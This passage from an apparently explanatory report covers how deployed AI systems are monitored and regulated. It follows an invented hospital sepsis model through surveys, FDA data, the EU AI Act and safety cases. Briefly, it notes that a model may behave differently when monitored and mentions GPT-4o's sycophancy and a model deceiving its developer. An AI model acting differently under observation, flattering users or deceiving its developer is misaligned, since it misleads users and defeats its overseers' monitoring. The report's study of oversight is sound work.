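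Rao and colleagues conducted the broadest of these surveys, and NIST released their findings in March 2026. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring. The hospital examples in the table are invented.

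| Category | Main question | What the sepsis hospital might measure | A difficulty that participants or papers raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of sepsis cases it catches | Correct answers to compare with are often missing |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | How often scores arrive late | Logs are scattered across many machines |
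| Human factors | How do people and the system interact? | How many alerts nurses dismiss | People ignore pop-up surveys, or only unhappy users answer |
| Security | Can anyone attack or misuse it? | Attempts to tamper with its inputs | A model may behave differently when it is monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Whether staff use it only as the rules allow | Rules differ between places and keep changing |
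| Large-scale impacts | What are its wider effects on people? | Whether some groups fare worse across a region | Harm spread over thousands of people may not appear in any single incident report |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if nurses dismiss alerts because the alerts arrive late, the problem belongs to both operations and human factors.

### What practitioners lack

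Participants repeatedly complained that they had no trusted standards. Some didn't know what to measure, whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools, or what to do when monitoring revealed an anomaly. Others asked how often to monitor (one attendee asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?") and who should do it.

Missing labels were another common problem, and methods designed to work with few labels only partly solve it. Logs can be hard to combine because the parts of a system often run in different places. An employer may also have no record of what staff do with AI on their personal accounts.

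Organisations have little incentive to share what they find. Participants mentioned that much of the information is proprietary and that nobody rewards companies for reporting incidents. Even a company willing to share its logs may be unable to, because they contain personal data or it has promised its business customers confidentiality. Companies may also lack a reason to build monitoring features if customers won't pay for them.

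Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting human factors. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because they counted workshop statements but, for the literature, papers with at least one relevant excerpt. Ten people raising the same concern could add ten to the workshop count, while a paper entirely about that concern would add only one to the literature count. The two sources also weren't independent, since workshop participants suggested some of the papers.

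The participants were not a random sample of organisations that use AI. The two smaller workshops were by invitation. At the largest, about 84 of the 157 attendees described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as organisations that deploy or distribute AI, though people could choose several roles. The organisers asked specifically about gaps and barriers, so participants were bound to name some. The organisers took notes instead of recording the sessions, and two reviewers sorted the statements. Total attendance is uncertain, because the figures for the three workshops add up to 216 but the methods appendix gives a total of over 250.

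This kind of evidence is good for finding out which problems exist, but it can't show what share of organisations have them or how many monitor their systems well.

### Many tools, few tests

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 37 academic sources and 57 others, such as material from practitioners and vendors. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation of it, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live use.

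For generative AI, most of the evidence comes from outside academic research and relies heavily on vendors' claims. Companies could have published better tests elsewhere or kept them private, so the review doesn't show that the other tools fail. But a hospital choosing between them would have little evidence for comparing them.

Naveed and colleagues found broad, largely automated support for observing systems, detecting problems and alerting staff. People still do much of the work of setting up monitors, investigating alarms and fixing faults. NIST's participants, however, listed detecting drift as a barrier. These findings can both be true because an automated tool can still miss problems or raise false alarms.

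Most of the methods focus on the model's inputs and outputs, and no source covered a whole system, from data preparation to the final use of the results. If the sepsis model's alerts get worse because a laboratory has changed its units, monitoring only the model may detect the decline but not its cause.

### Where the 9% comes from

Monitoring plans are easier to count in medicine, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the devices it authorises. Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment.

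The review they cite gives a narrower count. Of the summaries of 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023, 62 (9.0%) contained a prospective study for surveillance after release, meaning one that follows new cases as they occur. A manufacturer could have a surveillance plan without such a study, or have a study that the summary doesn't mention.

Of the 692 summaries, 487 included a performance study but only 257 gave the number of subjects, so at least 230 left out a study size that the manufacturer must have known. The 9% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many devices anyone monitors, though it is a fair measure of how rarely a hospital can learn from these documents how a manufacturer will study its device after release.

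A newer review, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that a predetermined change control plan was reported for 16.7% of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. These plans set out in advance how the manufacturer may modify the device. The two reviews looked for different things, so their figures don't show that surveillance has nearly doubled.

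### Three devices tested on patient outcomes

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for clinical trials instead of plans. They began with every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, then followed links from the FDA's summary pages to a public trial registry and searched for publications.

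Thirty-four devices (2.5%) were linked to registered trials. Twelve devices had results in the registry, and twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three devices (0.2%) had a trial whose main outcome was patient-centred, such as death, serious illness, quality of life or the ability to carry out daily activities. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for patient benefit.

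The paper's summary describes all 34 trials as prospective, but its table of trial designs lists four as retrospective, which would leave 30 devices, or 2.2%. A trial that recorded deaths as a secondary outcome wouldn't count among the three. The search also probably missed many trials that began after a device reached the market, since the FDA's summary usually wouldn't link to them. The count is therefore better evidence about testing before release than about what happened afterwards.

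Registered trials were much rarer for radiology devices (three of 1,059, or 0.3%) than for devices in other specialties (31 of 298, or 10%). Abulibdeh and colleagues note that they may have missed unregistered studies and manufacturers' internal tests. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the shortage of trials may not be specific to AI. But even a large undercount would not change the main finding. If ten times as many devices had been tested on patient outcomes, the share would be only about 2%.

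Abulibdeh and colleagues caution that missing publications don't necessarily mean deficient oversight. Manufacturers have to report certain problems to the FDA, which keeps a database of adverse events called MAUDE. But *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that MAUDE's reports on AI devices had many missing entries, and that the remaining information was often vague, inaccurate or misleading. The reports also contained nothing about whether a model's training data resembled the patients it was used on.

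This makes low rates of reported harm hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for 5.2% of 691 devices and recalls for 5.8%, so at least a few devices were recalled with no adverse event on record. Both rates were lower than those for non-AI devices cleared through the same route. AI devices may be safer, or their failures may be harder to notice, because when software misses a tumour on a scan, the error can look like an ordinary missed diagnosis.

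### What hospitals report checking

Hospitals report much more checking than the 9% suggests. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 62.6% of US hospitals that used machine learning in 2023 had evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models, and 45% had assessed them for bias. In 2024 these figures rose to 70.7% and 56.9%. That year, 58.1% of hospitals evaluated and monitored models after putting them into use.

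These percentages are shares of hospitals, while the 9% is a share of device summaries, so the figures don't contradict each other. Hospitals also use a lot of software that isn't a medical device, such as scheduling and billing programs.

The hospital figures could easily be too high, because they are self-reported. In the survey described in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, respondents estimated how much of their hospital's predictive AI had been evaluated on local data, and the researchers counted a hospital as doing a check if the check covered most or all of that AI. A hospital that monitors six of its ten models would therefore count the same as one that monitors all ten, and a hospital that monitors four would count the same as one that monitors none. Respondents may also have meant different things by monitoring, from a yearly look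 at average accuracy to a weekly test on a random sample.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals in 2025. It found that 81% used some kind of AI and 77% used generative AI, up from 32% for generative AI a year earlier. The most common use was drafting clinical notes from recordings of appointments. The questions about local checks covered predictive AI, so high rates of checking there don't show that hospitals also check these drafts.

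The surveys are not entirely consistent. Richwine and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of 71% for hospitals using predictive AI integrated with their records system, but their own figure for 2025 is 57%. A change in the questions or in who answered them seems a more likely explanation than so many hospitals switching off their models within a year. A similar change could explain part of the apparent rise in accuracy and bias checks between 2023 and 2024.

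### Teams that run agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on agents already in deployment, and interviewed 20 teams in depth. According to a summary of the results in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 74% of the agents depended mainly on human evaluation, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene.

If the 74% is based on the 86 people with deployed agents, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 83%, even assuming they were a random sample. The figure shows who judges an agent's work, but not how often or whether they continue after release. A team whose experts approve an agent once before launch could give the same answer as one that reviews its work every day.

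Frequent intervention is a kind of monitoring, because every few steps somebody sees what the agent has done. It becomes harder to keep up as agents work for longer, as Anthropic's coding agent did in its longest turns. But most of that agent's turns were short, and the survey covered agents in 26 fields, many of which probably give agents less freedom than programming does.

### What model developers disclose

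For the companies that build large general-purpose models, the best source is an annual index of how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was about 40, with IBM highest at 95 and xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14. The subjects companies disclosed least about included how people use the models and how that use affects the economy. Stanford University (2025) describes the industry as "systemically opaque" about use and its effects on society.

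The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall doesn't show that companies became that much less open. Wan and colleagues had changed many of the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They also gathered the information themselves for six companies, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher. The new companies don't account for the whole fall, because OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29. Some companies also clearly stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't.

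A company can score low and still monitor its models. Anthropic and OpenAI belong to a middle group that averaged only 36 points, but Anthropic uses Clio to study conversations, and OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days.

A high transparency score isn't evidence of close monitoring either. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the five developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored higher on average than the other eight developers in every area, including use and impact. Yet participants in NIST's workshops considered open-weight models harder to monitor, because the developer may have no record of what people do with a downloaded copy.

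## How continual monitoring is organised and what the law requires

Continual monitoring follows a cycle. A team records a baseline, chooses what to measure and which results should trigger an alert, and collects data. When there is an alert, someone investigates, and the team then corrects the system, restricts its use or withdraws it. The team tests again after every change because the old results describe the system as it was before the change.

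### A one-page plan for the sepsis model

Suppose the invented hospital admits 10,000 patients a year, 1,000 of whom develop sepsis. The model caught 80% of cases at release, and the hospital will not accept less than 75%. Its plan might look like this.

| Step | Owner | How often | What triggers action | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the baseline | Data team | At release and after every change | No result for some group of patients | Delay the release |
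| Check that scores arrive | IT staff on call | Continuously | No new scores for 30 minutes | Tell wards to check every patient hourly |
| Count the flags | Data team | Weekly | Fewer than 18 or more than 48 | Look for a change in patients or equipment |
| Measure the share of sepsis cases caught | Data team, with doctors checking a sample of outcomes | Monthly, over the last three months | Below 75% | Investigate within a week |
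| | | | Below about 69% | Decide the same day whether to suspend the flags |
| Watch how nurses respond | Head nurse | Monthly | Nurses act on fewer than half the flags within 30 minutes | Ask the nurses why, then change the alerts or the staffing |
| Compare patient groups | Clinical safety lead | Yearly | The model catches under 75% of cases in some group | Adjust the model or stop using it for that group |
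| Review incidents | Clinical safety lead | Within two days of a report | A death or serious delay that the model may have contributed to | Preserve all records and tell the supplier |

The alarm levels come from the number of cases. About 190 patients arrive each week and the model should flag about 33 of them, so chance alone would push the count past either limit only once every six years or so. Three months bring about 250 sepsis cases. If the model still catches 80% in the long run, any one check has about a 2% chance of coming out below 75%. At 69%, even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 75%. (Monthly checks also need the corrections for repeated testing described earlier.)

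The lower alarm prompts a decision about whether to suspend the flags, rather than suspending them automatically, because a successful model could set it off. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, and the model correctly flags 80 of them. If early treatment prevents sepsis in 40 of those 80, the records will show 40 cases caught and 20 missed, a catch rate of 67%. The safety lead therefore also checks the total number of sepsis cases. A fall from 100 to 60 suggests that the flags are preventing sepsis, whereas an unchanged total suggests that the model is failing.

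If the model is failing, the remedy depends on the cause. A software update may have stopped sending one ward's breathing rates to the model, in which case engineers can repair the connection without changing the model. If nearly all the missed cases are on the children's ward, the hospital can stop using the model there. If a new infection has changed what early sepsis looks like, the hospital may have to withdraw the model until the data team can retrain it.

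The plan also has to specify who can switch the system off. Marcus Schabacker, who runs the US patient safety organisation ECRI, told a conference in November 2026 that health systems should settle this before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), a report of the talk, distinguishes between the powers to override a device immediately, suspend it across a unit and bring it back into use. In the sepsis plan, any nurse or doctor can overrule a single flag. The senior doctor on duty can suspend the flags on a ward at any hour without asking anyone, and the safety lead can suspend them everywhere. Only a committee can restart them, and only after a new test.

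Switching the model off is safe only if the ward can manage without it. A hospital that has cut its routine checks from hourly to every four hours needs enough nurses to return to hourly checks, and a yearly drill would show whether it has them.

### Logs and who holds them

The plan depends on records that the software must save from the first day, because a log added later will cover only future patients. For each score, the hospital needs the time, the model version, the alarm threshold, whether anyone opened the flag and what they did next. It also needs the inputs exactly as the model received them. If a nurse types a temperature of 33.2 at ten o'clock and corrects it to 38.2 at noon, the medical record will later show only the corrected value. An investigator who reruns the model on that record will get a high score and won't be able to tell why there was no flag at ten.

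The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and requires organisations that use them to keep the logs for at least six months. The six-month minimum is too short for the sepsis model, because a hospital needs more than a year of logs to compare this winter with last winter. Keeping health data for longer creates a privacy risk, so the hospital should limit who can read the logs.

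Even a hospital with perfect logs has only part of the information. It knows what happened to its patients, but the supplier knows what data went into the model and whether other hospitals have reported the same fault. Sometimes only the nurse who ignored a flag knows why she did. Schabacker wants suppliers to provide something like a nutrition label, which would at least show whether the training data included patients like the hospital's own.

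A firm that sells a generative AI product, such as a medical chatbot, may have built it on another company's language model, which that company can change at any time. A hospital that buys the chatbot can require the supplier by contract to announce changes in advance, keep the old version available during testing and pass on reports from other customers.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The Act places its main monitoring duties on the providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. High-risk systems include many AI medical devices and software that selects job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. If a system keeps learning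 after release, its provider must also guard against feedback loops in which biased outputs become later inputs.

Article 15 contains no minimum figure for accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and they are late.

The current text of *Article 72*, published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires providers to "actively and systematically" gather and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. Each provider needs a written monitoring plan, and the effort should be proportionate to the system's risks. If the data show that a system no longer complies, another article requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

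The data may come from the organisations that use the system, but the duty doesn't cover sensitive operational data held by police and other law enforcement authorities. A company that sells face recognition to the police may therefore learn little about mistakes that lead to wrongful arrests.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives late standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it postpones the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. A commercial sepsis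 model would probably belong to the second group, as a medical device.

The Omnibus also changed the rules for the monitoring plan. The original *Chapter IX* required the Commission to adopt a binding act by 2 February 2026, setting out a template and a list of required contents. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk deadline, to publish guidance that includes a template. This gives providers more flexibility, but may make it harder for a hospital to compare two suppliers' plans.

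The Omnibus also makes fairness easier to monitor. To compare false alarm rates between ethnic groups, a hospital needs to know each patient's ethnicity, and EU law restricts the use of such data. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who need such data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this exception to organisations that use AI systems, where the processing is strictly necessary.

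It is less clear whether the duty to monitor has been delayed too. The Commission's proposal limited the delay to the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems and sets their requirements, and Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general application date did not change. On this basis, Digital Policy Alert's *European Union*, a tracker of new legislation, lists both articles as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in many regulated products. But Article 72 monitoring is meant to establish whether a system still meets requirements such as Article 15, which won't apply to those products until August 2028. If the tracker is right, providers already have to collect evidence of compliance with rules that do not yet apply. A court or the Commission may have to settle this.

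### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk.

Developers who sign that chapter promise to monitor these models after release. The Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, providing anonymous reporting channels and paying people who find faults. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model. They must update their safety report to the EU's AI Office when they have reason to think it no longer holds, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

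The safety chapter covers large-scale dangers, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control. It probably does not cover ordinary declines in quality, such as the one in 2025 when a server fault made some of Claude's answers worse.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. In the United States, some states have reporting laws for developers of the most advanced models.

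| Rule | Who must report | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | 15 days for most serious harm, 10 for a death, 5 for a serious security breach and 2 for disrupted infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
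| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours |

Under Article 73, a provider must report an incident once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. Causation is easy to establish when a robot injures somebody, but harder when a patient dies of sepsis that a model failed to flag. The patient might have died anyway, so a provider could honestly conclude that no report was due. For medical devices, most such reports go through the existing device laws instead. The provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation.

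The Californian law defines incidents narrowly. Most involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, although a model that deceives its developer can also count in some circumstances. The definition would not cover an update that caused a chatbot to flatter hundreds of millions of people.

### The FDA's plans for changes agreed in advance

American law has no equivalent of the AI Act, so monitoring duties depend on the industry. In medicine, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that manufacturers generally have to make a new submission to change a device after approval, which is a poor fit for software retrained every year.

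Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA can accept a manufacturer's planned changes and the tests for them in advance. Changes that follow the plan then need no new submission. The agency proposed these plans in 2019, and Congress authorised them in 2022. The FDA had accepted some plans before then, the first as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

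A plan for the sepsis model might allow its maker to retrain it each year on the latest three years of records, with the same inputs and definition of sepsis. The maker could release the new version only if it caught at least 75% of cases in a fresh random sample. Adding a blood test to the inputs, or using the model on children, would fall outside the plan and need a new submission.

Such a plan covers changes that the manufacturer makes, but does much less to address a model that stays the same while the patients change. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, identifies a similar gap in the FDA's quality rules. They require a new check after release when somebody changes the design, but performance can drift even if nobody does.

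Some hospitals also build their own models. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thinks these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

### Generative AI devices and monitoring after approval

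By June 2026 the FDA had apparently not authorised any device that uses generative AI. In August it published a discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices. According to Digital Health Insights, the paper says that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" a device could receive, and compares this with medical training, where no school tests students on every possible case.

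In its paper, the FDA suggests sorting a device's functions by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Before approval, manufacturers would combine benchmark tests with evidence from clinical use, which might come from a silent trial. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the options for monitoring after approval, including repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review samples of outputs and watching for drift. The FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect when another company changes the underlying language model. One idea is for that company to file confidential information about its model with the FDA, so device makers can refer to it in their own applications.

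The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. That trade seems reasonable for faults that appear only in use, but this depends on how quickly use grows. If testers see no serious errors in 300 cases, the true rate could still be about 1 in 100. A device that 20,000 patients use in its first month could then make 200 serious errors before the first monthly review. A staged release limited to 500 patients would reduce that number to 5.

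Lenz doubts that the FDA will make the exchange. Its guidance on other devices already allows data collected after approval to fill some gaps, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on this.

The proposals in FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* are for discussion only and are not yet policy. The paper leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. It received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington warns that formal guidance could be years away.

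### Government agencies' own AI

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for US federal agencies' own use of "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use and then monitor them for changes in performance, setting or data, with periodic human review. They must also offer affected people a way to appeal.

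An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet these requirements, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum therefore has a clearer consequence than most monitoring rules. But each agency chooses its own measures and alarm levels, so two agencies could both comply while one checks far more carefully.

### ECRI's contract to track devices in hospitals

ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI medical devices perform in real use. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that ECRI will form an advisory group of US hospitals, analyse more than 12 months of data from devices in use, and publish evaluation reports and interactive dashboards. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so it will not have results for a long time.

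ECRI had already extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI. Clinicians can report any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error, and ECRI investigates and shares its findings with them. The network resembles the public reporting system that Dai and colleagues proposed.

The two projects could strengthen each other, because data from the participating hospitals could show how many patients staff used a device on. The reports lack this number, which is needed to calculate a rate.

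The hospitals that volunteer will probably be better at monitoring than most, and perhaps better at using AI. A device that performs well there may still do badly in a small rural hospital. A bad result would be more informative, since a device that fails in well-prepared hospitals is unlikely to do better elsewhere.

### Are existing quality systems enough?

Medical device makers must already run quality systems that cover complaints, faulty products and feedback from use. In September 2025 the FDA asked how it should measure the performance of AI devices after release, and the industry answered that these systems were sufficient. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes the trade association AdvaMed, which opposed new frameworks "uniquely for AI". Olympus, which makes endoscopes, pointed out that manufacturers already collect device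 logs and complaints.

The industry has a good case against duplicate monitoring, because a company with one working process for finding and correcting faults is unlikely to become safer by running a second. Article 72 of the EU AI Act likewise lets many providers build AI monitoring into the systems they already have.

Complaints reveal only the faults that somebody notices. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that the agency's form for reporting problems has categories such as malfunction, injury and death, but none for risks specific to AI. The industry's position would be persuasive if quality systems included monthly accuracy checks on a random sample, but the general duty to collect feedback doesn't guarantee such checks.

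Congress has not yet taken a position on whether the FDA needs new powers to oversee AI devices after deployment. It has ordered the agency to report on the question.

### Which devices need surveillance?

Close monitoring of every AI device would be expensive, and the FDA has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand surveillance much. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) therefore proposes concentrating on devices that could cause serious harm and are also unpredictable, meaning that they can give different outputs for identical inputs. Other devices would remain under the ordinary safety rules.

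One proposal for AI medical devices includes two kinds of check. A device that adapts to new data would repeat its original approval test, often at first and then less and less often if its results stay stable. A device that is inherently unpredictable, as many generative models are, would need its errors monitored in clinical use. Hospitals with the same device would share summaries, but not patient records, through a common registry to see whether a problem was local.

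The registry is a good idea, and repeating the original test would detect when a developer had quietly changed a language model. But the definition of unpredictability leaves out many failures. A frozen sepsis model always gives the same patient the same score, so it would count as predictable and would not receive the extra surveillance. It would also get the same result every time the approval test was repeated, even if a new treatment had made its predictions useless. Coleman and Pencina do allow for further tests on hospitals' own data, which would be much more informative for such a model.

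Limiting surveillance according to potential harm is easier to defend. The hospital association supports this approach in comments reported by the trade magazine 24x7, warning that monitoring low-risk tools could divert attention from those used for diagnosis and treatment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) also calls for duties to increase with risk, but gradually. If a small difference in how a company describes its device leads to a much heavier burden, the company may design the device to avoid that burden instead of reducing the risk.

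### Should governments connect the data?

Different organisations hold the data on how people use AI, what goes wrong and how it affects society. A chatbot company might know that 2 million people asked about chest pain last year. A reporting system might hold 30 complaints about bad advice, and hospitals might know that heart attack patients are arriving later than they used to. None of them can tell from its own data whether the chatbot is causing the delay. A government that combined the three sets of data could at least check whether patients arrive later in the places where people use the chatbot most.

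Companies have little reason to do this themselves, and only a government could require all of them to count in the same way. The objections are also substantial. A central record of what people ask chatbots would attract hackers, as well as officials who want to watch their own citizens. Companies might record less if they expected to hand the records over. The comparison would still show only a correlation, since regions with heavy chatbot use may differ in many other ways.

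Much of the benefit of monitoring doesn't require individual records. Companies could report monthly totals by region and type of use, leaving out small groups, and those totals would be enough to calculate rates. They would miss rare harms, and somebody would have to check that companies count honestly.

### How long should a certificate last?

Some high-risk AI systems need a certificate from an independent assessor before they can go on sale in the EU. Under the AI Act, a certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the uses the Act lists separately, after which the assessor can renew it. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes the provider planned and documented at the start do not count as substantial. For many of the listed uses, including hiring, providers assess their own systems and need no certificate.

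If the maker of the sepsis model retrains it every year as planned, one five-year certificate could cover five different models. The assessor would audit the maker's quality system periodically but might examine only the first model closely. A frozen model would not require a new assessment, because the model itself doesn't change, even if its accuracy falls sharply within a month as Instacart's did.

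Certificates that expire sooner would help with gradual decline, but they cost money, and even a one-year certificate would be too slow to catch a sudden change. It might be better for a certificate to stay valid only while the provider keeps passing a test on fresh cases. In the earlier example, such a test needed about 720 labelled cases. A large hospital group could afford that once a year, but a small supplier with few customers perhaps could not.

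### Safety cases that change with the data

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written them. For the sepsis model, the main claim might be that patients are at least as safe with the flags as without them. That claim would rest on narrower ones: that the model catches at least 75% of cases, that nurses respond within 30 minutes, and that staff notice within 30 minutes if the model stops producing scores.

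A safety case that the hospital writes once and files has the same weakness as a certificate. The hospital can instead attach a measurement to each claim and reopen the argument when a measurement contradicts its claim. UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles, takes this approach and calls the measurements safety performance indicators. The hospital's monitoring plan already includes most of the measurements it needs. If nurses begin to take an hour to respond, the safety lead can see which part of the argument has failed, even though the model is as accurate as before.

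This also gives the hospital a reason to monitor the assumptions behind its safety case. The claim that patients are at least as safe might assume that nurses still check everyone hourly. If the hospital later cuts those checks, monitoring the model will not trigger an alarm, but the safety case will be wrong until somebody revises it.

The method works only for claims that somebody thought to include. Whoever writes a safety case also usually works for the organisation that wants to use the system, and may choose indicators that are easy to satisfy. An outside reviewer can reduce that problem by looking for evidence against each claim, starting with incidents that the indicators did not predict.
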